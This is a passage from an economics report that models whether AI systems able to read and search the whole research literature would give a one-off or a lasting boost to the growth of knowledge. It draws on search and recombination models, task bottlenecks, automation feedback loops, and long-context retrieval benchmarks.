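If every recipe takes some effort to try, a thin tail makes φ keep falling as knowledge accumulates. With an exponential tail, output per researcher falls in proportion to e^(−A), so φ at any moment is −A, which would be about −7.5 after a thousand recipes and −14.4 after a million. An access elasticity between 0 and 1 could offset almost none of that, which makes this the strongest case for the fishing-out view.

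Jones avoids this outcome by letting researchers evaluate whole ingredients instead of single recipes. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and so adds 0.69 to the expected best. Productivity then rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, so if ingredients grow by 2 per cent a year, productivity does too. The result holds for the exponential, the normal and several other common distributions. But if the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed, the tail is thicker and growth accelerates without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, the tail is so thin that productivity rises only linearly and its growth rate falls towards zero.

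But somebody has to evaluate all those recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that 266 ideas already give about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. The essay interprets Jones's model as a two-stage process in which researchers sort through the combinations without effort and then work only on the promising ones. Advocates of AI readers hope for something close to this effortless sorting, so the model is less at odds with their view than its thin tails suggest.

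Its growth formula confirms this. Write s for the percentage by which evaluating new ingredients becomes easier when researchers have evaluated 1 per cent more of them, and b for the thinness of the tail, which is 1 for the exponential and 2 for the normal. Long-run growth in productivity is

g = λn / (b (1 − s))

so that, measured in productivity, φ = 1 − b(1 − s). Jones notes that this allows ideas to get harder to find through b while researchers still stand on shoulders through s. With a normal tail and s = 0.5, φ is 0. If better readers raised s to 0.75, φ would rise to 0.5 and long-run growth would double. It would also double with an exponential tail.

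In the difference a − f, by contrast, changes in a matter little when f is large. Whether scarce ideas outweigh the benefit of better reading therefore depends on whether scarcity subtracts from that benefit or multiplies it. In the model, s is a fixed number that could be negative, so the model does not show how far reading could raise it.

### Low-hanging fruit and complexity

Tyler Cowen, in 2011, and Robert Gordon, in 2016, made the argument without search models. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, earlier generations picked the low-hanging fruit, so good ideas are now harder to find. They cite Gordon's figures for US total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994. After a rebound to 1.03 per cent during the information technology boom,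 growth slowed to 0.40 per cent between 2004 and 2014. Steady depletion does not easily explain the rebound. The burden of knowledge would also predict the slowdown, so the figures can't show whether the good ideas had run out or researchers could no longer reach them.

A separate argument concerns the search itself. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues keep a version of their assumption that complexity eventually overwhelms any search technology. They assume that the number of combinations a team can effectively search grows only in line with the number of ideas.

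Still, a good searcher need not visit every combination. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that sterile combinations do not even present themselves to an inventor's mind. The assumption also limits what searchers can do with a growing supply of ideas. It does not show that ideas run out, so it is no evidence for a large f.

### Informed researchers do not draw at random

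The record rule requires each draw to be independent of earlier ones, but researchers learn from earlier attempts. Edison tried thousands of materials for his light bulb filament. A chemist who knew which ones had burned out would not test them again, and might guess which others would fail for the same reason.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model this kind of informed search. A predictive model, which may be a theory, a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives every candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests candidates from the top of the ranking down, and stops at the first success or when the next candidate is not worth testing. Better predictions "swivel" the curve of success rates, raising the chances of the candidates at the top of the list and lowering the chances of most others.

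Suppose, for example, that 10 of 1,000 molecules work. Finding the first by testing in random order takes 91 tests on average. Now suppose an AI model places eight of the ten somewhere in its top 50. Testing those first, a researcher finds a working molecule after about six tests on average and has all eight after 50 at most. But only two remain among the other 950, and finding the next takes more than 300 tests on average. The model leads to earlier discoveries but doesn't increase the number of molecules that work. When the supply is fixed, better search would even make research productivity seem to collapse faster, because the easy finds would all come at the start.

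So the reply is correct about the odds, but the effect it describes changes only the level on its own. Avoiding repeats also changes only the level. If half of all draws repeated earlier ones, a researcher who had read every report could at most double the useful draws, and the gain would be the 0.69 or the 2^(1/α) already described.

Informed search would change the exponent only if its advantage over random search kept growing with the literature. Suppose that a 1 per cent larger stock of knowledge makes each informed draw worth a per cent more random draws. The exponent in Kortum's model then becomes

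φ = 1 − α + a

which is the access elasticity minus the thinning elasticity, with f = α − 1 as before. The improvement comes entirely through a, and f stays the same. If a cannot exceed 1, then φ cannot exceed 2 − α. With α at 2.4, a machine that used everything it read would raise φ from −1.4 to −0.4 compared with a searcher whose a was zero. That is a large change, yet discoveries would still get harder to make in absolute terms.

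The model applies mainly to narrow tools. Agrawal and colleagues chose fixed design spaces, such as the set of possible molecules, because they thought these best described how scientists were using AI at the time. They suggested a model of combining ideas might suit AI systems that approached human-like general intelligence. The assumption that the space stays fixed is much harder to defend for those systems.

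### Discoveries that restock the pond

A deeper objection is that the supply of potential ideas is not fixed. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as an agricultural station breeds new plant varieties from existing ones. Each successful cross becomes material for more. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process an abundance of potential ones into usable form.

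*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a worked example. A society with 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and if 1 per cent of them are viable, it gains 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas allow 6,076 further pairs, which yield another 61. Growth looks gradual for several rounds and then explodes. By the sixth round, there are about 150 million untested pairs. If each test costs $1 million, a $21 trillion economy could afford only 21 million tests a year, even if it spent its entire output on them. From that point, progress depends on how many pairs the society can afford to test, and hardly at all on how many ideas it has.

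This reply does affect f, because each discovery adds to the supply of undiscovered ideas as well as taking from it. But it depends on the share of viable pairs staying at 1 per cent. If combinations of complicated things succeed less and less often, f rises again, and Weitzman's analysis includes cases in which growth stops. The reply also does little by itself to show that AI readers in particular make a difference, since discoveries replenish the supply of ideas for human researchers too. In Weitzman's model the scarce resource is the capacity to test ideas, and more of it would count as a gain in effort or in δ.

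Kortum did not rule out restocking. He left knowledge spillovers out of his 1994 model to keep it simple, not because he thought them unimportant, and suggested adding them by letting successful research shift the distribution of undiscovered techniques. *Innovation as a search process*, a short textbook treatment of his model, shows that with a fixed distribution and a fixed number of researchers, innovations become ever rarer and growth fades to zero. It attributes this to researchers searching the same old possibilities, and argues that real researchers learn to look for things more advanced than anything they would have thought of before.

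The text represents this learning by assuming that the worst technique a researcher might now draw is always a fixed fraction χ (chi) of the current best. The frequency of innovations is then proportional to χ^α and no longer falls as technology improves. A fixed group of researchers can therefore sustain constant growth, which means φ is 1.

Better-read researchers could help in two ways. They might start their search closer to the frontier, which would raise χ. With α = 2.4, raising χ from 0.25 to 0.5 would make innovations about five times as frequent, but that is a level change. Alternatively, they might keep the starting point from falling behind as the frontier moves. If the starting point rises by 0.25 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement in the best technique, φ is −0.8. If it rises by 0.5 per cent, φ is −0.2, and φ reaches 1 only if the two rise at the same rate. This second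 improvement lowers f, so f depends partly on who is searching, contrary to the central claim of the fishing-out view.

Jones offers defenders of that view a way to keep a fixed distribution. He lets it cover all past, present and future technologies, some of which can be invented only after others. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, but it was always in the distribution. On this account, a new region is a part of the distribution that nobody could reach before. That seems right philosophically, but in practice the speed at which the reachable part grows would still affect f.

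Evidence is mixed on whether new connections between technologies are refilling the pool of ideas. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. In the model behind that work, researchers exhaust the pool unless new connections refill it. Yet Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of US patents that combine existing technologies in a new way rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. Studies of US patents can thus reach opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as a technology and as a new connection.

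Drugs allow a cleaner measure, because chemists can break a molecule into functional groups, small clusters of atoms that determine how it behaves. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng 2025) does this for patented anti-allergy drugs. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs were new combinations of known groups, and 13 per cent introduced a group no earlier drug had used. The share introducing new groups fell over time, while the share recombining known groups rose. In a growth model fitted to these data, recombination sustains growth even as new groups become rare. Without recombination, growth falls by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually to zero.

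This partly supports both sides, since the basic ingredients become scarcer while new combinations keep appearing. But the evidence comes from one class of relatively simple drugs, and the long-run result is a property of the model. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, the writer Jason Crawford makes a broader historical case against the low-hanging-fruit argument. He accepts that some areas of innovation may slow down but expects people to keep discovering new ones. That history is compatible with a theory of depletion within fields if new fields open often enough.

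### A distribution nobody has seen

All these models depend on the upper tail of a distribution that no one can inspect, because researchers see only the ideas that somebody has found. Kortum inferred a power law by working out which distribution would produce the trends in patents, productivity and research staff if researchers drew at random and learned nothing from each other. His flat patent series excludes patents that foreigners took out in the United States, and he acknowledged that the total would have shown a clear upward trend. Jones points to rising numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications as support for his own model, in which the tail is thin and the flow of new ideas has to grow. The choice between these two very different tails therefore depends partly on which patents one counts.

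Another difficulty is that past growth can identify only the net exponent, which combines the tail index α with human researchers' access elasticity a. An exponent of −1.4 fits a tail index of 2.4 if researchers' access does not grow, but it fits a tail index of 2.9 equally well if their access elasticity is 0.5. This changes neither f nor the level of research output, but it makes any particular value of f much less certain, including the high values on which the fishing-out view relies. Separating α from a would require comparing searchers who look for the same ideas but differ in how much of the literature they can use.

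## The view that AI changes other terms of the equation

The absorption and fishing-out views differ on φ, but AI could transform research without changing φ. The idea production function has other terms, and AI can supply more research effort or make existing effort more productive. Benjamin Jones's work on the burden of knowledge underlies the absorption view, yet he holds φ constant when he models AI in research.

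### Research as a set of tasks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, breaks research down into tasks such as choosing a question, collecting data, running tests and writing up the results. In the notation used here, his equation is

dA/dt = δ A^φ R

where R replaces L^λ and is a kind of average of what people and machines achieve at all the tasks. People can do every task. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. AI raises R by taking over more tasks or by getting better at those it already does. How much this helps depends on bottlenecks, meaning how far poor performance at one task holds back the whole project.

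The strength of the bottlenecks depends on a parameter ρ (rho), which sets the type of average. (The paper calls it θ, but the combinatorial model already uses that letter.) In the table, productivity stays at 1 for half the tasks in a field while machines improve at the other half.

| Productivity at the improving half | Arithmetic mean (ρ = 1) | Geometric mean (ρ = 0) | Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) |
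|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 2 |

Jones used the last figure in his 2026 talk, where he said that "bottlenecks kill infinities". If AI did half the tasks in cancer research perfectly, instantly and for free, and the harmonic mean applied, output would only double, because the other half would still limit it.

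The doubling assumes that people keep dividing their effort as before. In the paper's full model, a laboratory moves its money to where it does the most good. If machines did half the work for nothing, the laboratory could spend twice as much on the other half, and progress would be four times as fast. More generally, when ρ is −1, perfecting tasks that take up a share s of the budget multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − s)². Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, so machines that were infinitely productive at all the other tasks would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those other tasks, and the rest still needed laboratory equipment, materials and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

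AI has more effect in the model when it takes over work that people do now. AI that took over a quarter of current human tasks could speed up progress at most fourfold, even if it were infinitely capable. At half the tasks the limit is ninefold, and at 90 per cent it is 225-fold. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, so it would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent it was.

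These limits depend on ρ being close to −1. Jones takes that value from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found ρ below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they estimated it from differences between people, so the result is only indirect evidence about machines.

He also cites history as evidence for bottlenecks. Over the past five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17, while total factor productivity has roughly tripled. Economists can now run regressions in seconds that would take a lifetime by hand, yet their understanding of the economy has not improved dramatically. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if φ is well below 1, progress would have slowed without better machines. Modest progress could therefore also mean that computers helped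 a great deal.

The multiples above measure the gain at the moment the AI arrives. They are level changes, so their effect on growth fades. With φ at −2.1, the US estimate mentioned earlier, a 2.25-fold gain in research productivity would eventually leave the stock of knowledge only about 30 per cent larger than it would have been.

### Reading as one task among many

In this framework, reviewing the literature is one of many tasks. Suppose it takes up 10 per cent of a laboratory's budget. With ρ at −1, a machine that read everything perfectly and for free would speed up progress by 23 per cent, which is a level change. If reading took up a quarter of the budget, the level change would be 78 per cent.

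Machine reading might also improve as the literature grew, but this would raise the exponent only slightly. In the model, a 1 per cent improvement at a task raises the rate of progress by 1 per cent times the task's share of spending. If 1 per cent growth in the literature made machine reading 1 per cent more productive, and reading took up 10 per cent of spending, the exponent would in effect rise by 0.1. The rise would shrink as reading got cheaper and its share of spending fell.

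An advocate of the absorption view would object that reading is not a separate task. What researchers know affects which question they ask, which experiment they run and whether they recognise an odd result as important, so wider knowledge could improve every task. Jones partly concedes this, writing that AI's ability to bring together wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage and that his model captures creative search in only a simple way. He assumes that φ is constant, so his model can't test whether it is.

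So far, scientists seem to use AI mostly for particular tasks. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. Almost all the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and the most common reason they gave was that it would complete research tasks faster.

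*How scientists use Claude* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic with Benjamin Jones among its lead authors, examined 207,000 research sessions with the company's model Claude. According to PyTorch Korea's summary (2026), researchers used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks that researchers in an accompanying survey rated most important. These records show what people currently ask for, so they provide little evidence about what an AI that chose its own questions could gain from wide reading.

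### When testing is the slow stage

The order of the tasks matters as well as their number. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into four stages, the last of which is testing. In the slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), Oettl uses these stages to explain why software differs from drug discovery and chip design. Testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes. In software, almost every stage takes place on a computer, so an AI system can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without them.

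Suppose a drug project takes twelve months, nine of them for laboratory tests. If AI did all the other work instantly, each project would still take nine months, and the laboratory would finish only a third more projects a year. A software project with nine months of testing would not have this limit if AI could run the tests.

Mathematics and theoretical computer science resemble software in this respect. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how proof-checking languages such as Lean made it much easier to validate new results, which had been a critical bottleneck. It predicts that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how well they can remove such bottlenecks.

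In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) conclude from a survey of more than 600 scientists that research bottlenecks are shifting towards physical experiments and validation. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a good deal of time spent checking AI output.

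One would expect the backlog to grow if AI speeds up the production of ideas more than the testing of them, but the size of a backlog doesn't measure the quality of the ideas in it. In the earlier example with 1,000 molecules, a good ranking cut the average number of tests before the first success from 91 to about six. A laboratory that can run no more tests than before can still make more discoveries if AI helps it choose better tests. Limited testing capacity therefore restricts discovery less than one would estimate from the number of tests alone, though the gain from better choices is also limited, since at best every test succeeds.

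A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that one stage of research can speed up without the rest. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. After six months, these scientists had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. A social science paper can take years, so some of the extra projects may still become papers.

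The acceleration scenarios in Anthropic's report on scientists show the same contrast between computer work and physical work. According to PyTorch Korea's summary, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and output in those fields could rise by up to 15 or 16 times if AI took over every step that does not involve physical work. The report presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

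### Feedback between fields

Jones's model treats improvements in AI as coming from outside the model, but they come from research, some of which AI now does. Davidson and colleagues trace this feedback through several fields at once. Better software and chips increase the supply of AI labour, which can then work in every field, including software and chip research.

Each field has its own difficulty parameter. Davidson and colleagues use estimates of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for technology in the wider economy. The corresponding values of φ are 0, 0.8 and −2.1, all below 1.

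The threshold can be worked out by hand in a simplified version of the model. AI labour is the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and the stock of computers. AI does a share s of the tasks in every research field and in ordinary production, so 1 per cent more AI labour raises total labour by s per cent. The number of people stays constant, and λ is 1. As in the first section, the growth rate of knowledge in a field then equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β.

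The growth of the stock of computers takes one more step to calculate, because it depends on the economy. The calculation assumes that the stock grows as fast as output, and that labour receives 0.6 of output and capital 0.4. When AI labour grows by 1 per cent, the wider economy's technology improves by s/3.1, or 0.32s, per cent, and the extra labour directly adds 0.6s per cent to output. The percentage growth of capital, k, is then given by k = 0.32s + 0.6s + 0.4k, so k is 1.54s.

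| Source of AI labour | Growth from each 1% growth in AI labour | Value when s = 13.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | s / 1 = s | 0.13% |
| Hardware efficiency | s / 0.2 = 5s | 0.66% |
| Stock of computers | 1.54s | 0.20% |
| Total | 7.54s | 1.00% |

If the total is below 1 per cent, the feedback fades because each round of the loop is weaker than the last, while above 1 per cent growth accelerates. AI needs to do only about 13 per cent of the tasks (1/7.54) to reach this threshold.

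The main simulation by Davidson and colleagues instead assumes full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. In the simplified version, software then contributes 1 per cent, hardware 0.25 and computers about 0.08. The total of 1.33 is well above the threshold, which agrees with their result that growth reaches a singularity within six years. Software alone would contribute exactly 1, so even the small amount of automation elsewhere pushes the total over the threshold.

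About two thirds of the feedback in the 13 per cent case comes from hardware, because its β is so low. If β for hardware were 1, as it is for software, the threshold would rise to about 28 per cent. Hardware is also a field where, as Oettl points out, testing requires physical processes. A higher access elasticity would lower every β and therefore the threshold, but the model produces an explosion without one.

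The result depends more heavily on how easily one task can substitute for another. The 13 per cent calculation uses the geometric mean, in which abundant AI labour can make up for scarce human labour without limit, so automating tasks that took up 13 per cent of the budget starts an explosion. Jones rejects the assumption of unlimited substitution for research and uses the harmonic mean. In his model, even infinite AI labour at those tasks would give research a one-time speedup of only about a third.

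Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones's formula supports this. With ρ at −1 and perfect machines, each halving of the share of tasks left to people quadruples the rate of progress. Jones accepts that superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly automation will reach the remaining human tasks, especially those that involve physical work.

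Past automation suggests a slower process. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti studied key sectors of the US economy and found that the productivity of capital had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined. They argue that automation helps mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. They also argue that weak links, meaning tasks that remain hard to improve, restrain the growth explosion, though they describe their numbers as very preliminary.

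*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds the mathematical objection that growth is less likely to become infinite at a finite date than recent economic models imply, and that a neglected class of growth paths is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. It also treats the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop as pivotal. A new chip or data centre can take years, so feedback through hardware may be strong but slow.

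### More effort or a higher exponent

In all these models, automation can cancel diminishing returns without anyone absorbing a larger share of what is known. An economist who sees only the faster growth could easily wrongly attribute it to a rise in φ.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and a φ of 0, so past knowledge neither helps nor hinders new research. AI labour then grows so quickly that total effort doubles whenever the stock of knowledge doubles. The amount of new knowledge each year also doubles, so the field keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. An economist who counts only the 100 people will conclude that φ has risen to 1, but counting the AI labour as well will show that it is still 0.

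Economists could also make the opposite mistake. AI systems might do better research partly because they have more to read. An economist who recorded that improvement as an increase in effective AI labour would miss a real rise in φ. One way to separate the two would be to give the same AI model the same computing budget and research problems, but access to the literature as it stood at different dates. Any difference in its results would then come from the knowledge available to it.

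## Whether reading everything gives a one-off gain or a lasting one

Such an experiment would show whether a larger literature makes an AI system a better researcher. Long-run growth also depends on whether the benefit keeps increasing as the literature grows. The calculations in this section are this report's own, based on the models explained above, and most of their inputs are illustrative.

### Five readers

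Suppose a fieldhas a million papers, each counting as one unit of knowledge, and five researchers who differ only in how many papers they can use. The first can use 1,000, however many exist. The number the second can use grows with the square root of the total, and the third can always use 0.1 per cent of the total. The fourth can use every paper, and the fifth can use every paper up to a limit of 10 million.

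| Reader | Usable papers out of 1 million | Out of 10 million | Out of 100 million | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Square root | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Constant share | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Everything | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 |
| Large fixed capacity | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million | 1, then 0 |

Suppose that the thinning elasticity f is 1, so that fishing-out alone halves the discoveries from a given effort whenever the stock doubles, and that output is otherwise proportional to usable papers. The next table sets the first reader's initial output to 1. Its last column assumes, as in earlier examples, that λ is 0.75 and the research force grows by 4 per cent a year.

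| Reader | Output per unit of effort at 1 million papers | At 10 million | At 100 million | Long-run growth of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| Square root | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Constant share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Large fixed capacity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.5% |

The reader of everything always produces a thousand times as much as the constant-share reader from the same effort, but both have the same exponent and the same long-run growth. The constant-share reader starts out no better than the reader with a small fixed capacity, but produces a hundred times as much as that reader once the literature has grown a hundredfold.

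The reader who can use at most 10 million papers matches the reader of everything until the literature exceeds that number. After that, its output falls as fast as that of the reader who can use only 1,000. With a β of 2, this 10,000-fold difference in capacity would eventually give a field staffed by the higher-capacity readers 100 times as much knowledge as one staffed by the weakest readers, but knowledge in both fields would grow at 1.5 per cent a year.

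A lasting change in the exponent therefore requires reading capacity that grows as fast as knowledge. But a large fixed capacity could look like a lasting change for a long time. The literature takes 28 years to grow tenfold at 8.5 per cent a year, the middle of the range that Agrawal and colleagues cite for the growth of scientific papers. It would take less than six years if automated researchers published enough to raise that growth to 50 per cent a year.

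The size of the change also depends on the researchers the machines replace. If human researchers have an a of 0.5, a machine with an a of 1 adds 0.5 to φ. If search engines have already raised the human a to 0.9, the same machine adds only 0.1, no matter how many more papers it can use.

### How much fits in a context window

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can process at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of up to about a million tokens. At the paper's rate of 1.33 tokens per English word, a window of that size holds about 750,000 words, or 100 papers of 7,500 words each. Once a literature exceeds that, a model that relied on its window alone would have a = 0.

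Models use long texts less well than short ones, even when the texts fit within their context window. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks such as retrieving passages, answering questions and understanding code, with texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. When the upper limit rose from 128,000 tokens to a million, overall scores fell by 24 per cent on average. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell the least, by 8.5 per cent, and the score of one version of GLM-4.7 fell by 60.5 per cent.

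These scores give a rough estimate of a. If a model's score is the share of the text it can use, the average model gets about six times as much usable text from an input eight times as long, which makes a about 0.87. The estimate is about 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.55 for the weakest model. But a test score isn't really a share of a text, and each of these scores is an average over many lengths. ATLAS also cuts out the middle of any text that exceeds a model's window, so some of the losses come from small windows rather than poor reading.

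Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score in ATLAS fell from 85 to 50 when the limit rose to a million tokens. Retrieval has improved quickly since then. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, Astra scored 96.3 per cent on a similar test, with eight passages hidden in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI's previous model scored 73.8 per cent. If the trend continues, the value of *a* for finding things within a window will soon be very close to 1.

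Combining facts is harder than finding them. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 23.9 percentage points as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, and questions that required facts from several documents were affected most. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) argues that such failures also depend on how much of the text a question draws on and how widely the evidence is scattered.

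Some models have trouble with much shorter texts. The three models in *General Decision Models* (2026) all lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens, the length of a paper and a half, and used evidence near the middle least. The best systems of late 2026 probably do better than the models in either study. But the absorption view depends on combining distant pieces of knowledge, so tests where a model has to find a hidden passage give too favourable an impression of a.

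### Searching instead of reading

Like a human researcher, a model doesn't have to keep a whole library in mind. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and gave models a tool for reading them selectively. They also used compaction, in which a model replaces its record of past steps with a summary. With contexts of roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, leading models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of tasks.

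Short contexts are also cheaper. On three open-weight models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Other developers are also moving toward short contexts. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can take notes as its window fills up and search earlier windows for details missing from its notes.

If selective reading works this well, the size of the context window no longer limits access. But the tasks were modest compared with using a scientific literature. One benchmark, for example, asked questions whose answers lay in two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Access to scientific literature depends on whether search can still find the right papers as the literature grows.

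As the literature grows, search tools would have to keep improving just to stay equally useful. Suppose that ten papers out of a million are relevant to a question, and that a tool finds all ten but also wrongly returns one in every 100,000 of the rest. It returns about 20 papers, half of them useful. Now suppose the literature grows to 100 million papers, but only the same ten are relevant. The tool returns those ten along with about 1,000 others. An AI system that can read only 20 of them, and can't tell in advance which are best, will on average read fewer than one useful paper. To prevent this decline, the tool's error rate would have to fall as fast as the literature grows.

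*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) reports that language models can pick out the few relevant studies in large collections, including papers with usable data that ordinary searches tend to miss. But a study of the right disease may still be unsuitable because of its patients, comparison group or design. *MetaSyn* (2026), which tests AI agents on published meta-analyses, scores how well they find studies separately from how well they choose which ones to include.

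How an agent accesses the library also matters. According to *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), search agents usually see only a fixed number of top-ranked candidates at each step, though they can change the query and try again. Newer systems let the agent search and open the raw files itself. A fixed list need not make *a* zero if the ranking improves as the library grows, but an agent with a fixed number of searches can open only a limited number of papers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tests six AI tools against a published review of 102 articles, using entry-level subscriptions that cap how much each tool can search. Under such a cap, a tool does not read more as the literature grows.

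Larger systems run into the limit differently. *SciLENS* (2026) describes an agent that works over an index of about 12 million academic records. When it surveys a whole field, the material it retrieves can use up its context, so it turns complex citation networks into charts, which take up less room. The agent performs about as well as GPT-5.2 on six scientific benchmarks, but these don't show whether it would do better with 24 million records than with 12 million.

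A fixed-size summary can answer some questions about a stock of any size. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) condenses long streams of records into a two-kilobyte summary and passes it to a language model. The summary's relative error stays the same however long the stream is, so *a* is effectively 1 for these questions. The method answers questions about aggregates, such as counts, but it would not preserve an odd result whose importance nobody had foreseen, which is often what a scientist most needs from the literature.

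### Retraining and the price of reading

A model can also take in a literature through training. The developer pays for this once, and every copy of the model then starts with what the training has stored, but the model goes out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June, a lag of two to three months. If the literature grows by 8.5 per cent a year, a three-month lag leaves out about 2 per cent of it.

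A constant lag has little effect on the exponent. As long as the literature grows at a steady rate, the model misses a constant share of it, so a remains 1 and only the level is lower. Even if the literature doubled every year, a three-month lag would leave out only 16 per cent of it. The missing share would rise only while growth was speeding up, and search could fill much of the gap.

Gaps in coverage work the same way. Anthropic's web crawler does not visit pages that require a password or sign-in, though the company also trains on private datasets. The exponent would not fall if a constant fraction of research stayed out of reach, but it would if that fraction kept growing.

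How much a model retains is less clear. On factual questions without access to documents, Mythos 5.1, the more permissive version of the model, gave more correct and more incorrect answers than its predecessor, and its net score was slightly lower. The difference was within the margin of error, but the result shows that later training data does not guarantee better recall.

Reading papers at the time of use has a cost that training avoids. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a paper of 7,500 words costs about 10 cents to process, and 12 million such papers would cost $1.2 million. If every research project needed its own full reading, that cost would double whenever the literature doubled. A laboratory with a fixed budget could read only the same number of papers each year, so *a* would be zero.

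A fixed budget can keep covering the whole literature if the price of reading each paper falls fast enough. With the literature growing by 8.5 per cent a year, that price has to fall by about 8 per cent a year. The price of computing has fallen much faster than that for decades. If the literature grew by 50 per cent a year, the price of reading would have to fall by a third every year, which is harder but possible.

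Cheaper computing can produce lasting growth without changing φ. Suppose that reading capacity is too small for the whole literature but grows by c per cent a year as computing prices fall. With the same f of 1 and the same growth in effort as before, long-run growth is (3 + c)/2 per cent. This is 2.5 per cent when c is 2, compared with 1.5 per cent when capacity is fixed. The gain lasts as long as prices keep falling, but a is 0 because, if computing stayed constant, a larger literature would not increase the amount that anyone could use.

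Once c reaches 3, capacity keeps up with the literature and growth is 3 per cent. Further price cuts add nothing because everything is already being read. An economist would see the slower case as a steady rise in δ. The model by Davidson and colleagues already counts cheaper computing as additional AI labour, so attributing a higher φ to the same chips would count part of the gain twice.

The evidence makes it plausible that a is close to 1 for looking things up. It is probably lower for combining what many papers contain, but the tests cover too little text to show how much lower. A library a thousand times larger would exceed anything these benchmarks measure.

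### A tenfold speed-up against a higher exponent

How much increasing *a* would matter depends on how steep the diminishing returns already are. Davidson and colleagues use β estimates of 3.1 for the wider economy and 1 for software, which lead to very different results.

Consider first a pure level change that multiplies δ by 10. Growth returns to its long-run rate once A^β is ten times as large as it would otherwise have been, so the stock of knowledge ends up larger by a factor of

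10^(1/β)

This is about 2.1 for the wider economy and 10 for software. If effort kept growing as before, growth in the wider economy would jump from about 1 per cent a year to nearly 10 per cent, then fall back below 3 per cent after ten years.

Suppose instead that a rises by 0.5 and output is unchanged on the day of the rise. In the table, the second row lets effort grow at a rate set outside the model. The last two rows assume that AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to knowledge, and λ is 1.

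| | Wider economy | Software |
|---|---|---|
| β at the start | 3.1 | 1 |
| Long-run stock after a tenfold level change | 2.1 times as large | 10 times as large |
| β after a rises by 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Effect of each doubling of knowledge on growth, old a | −77% | none |
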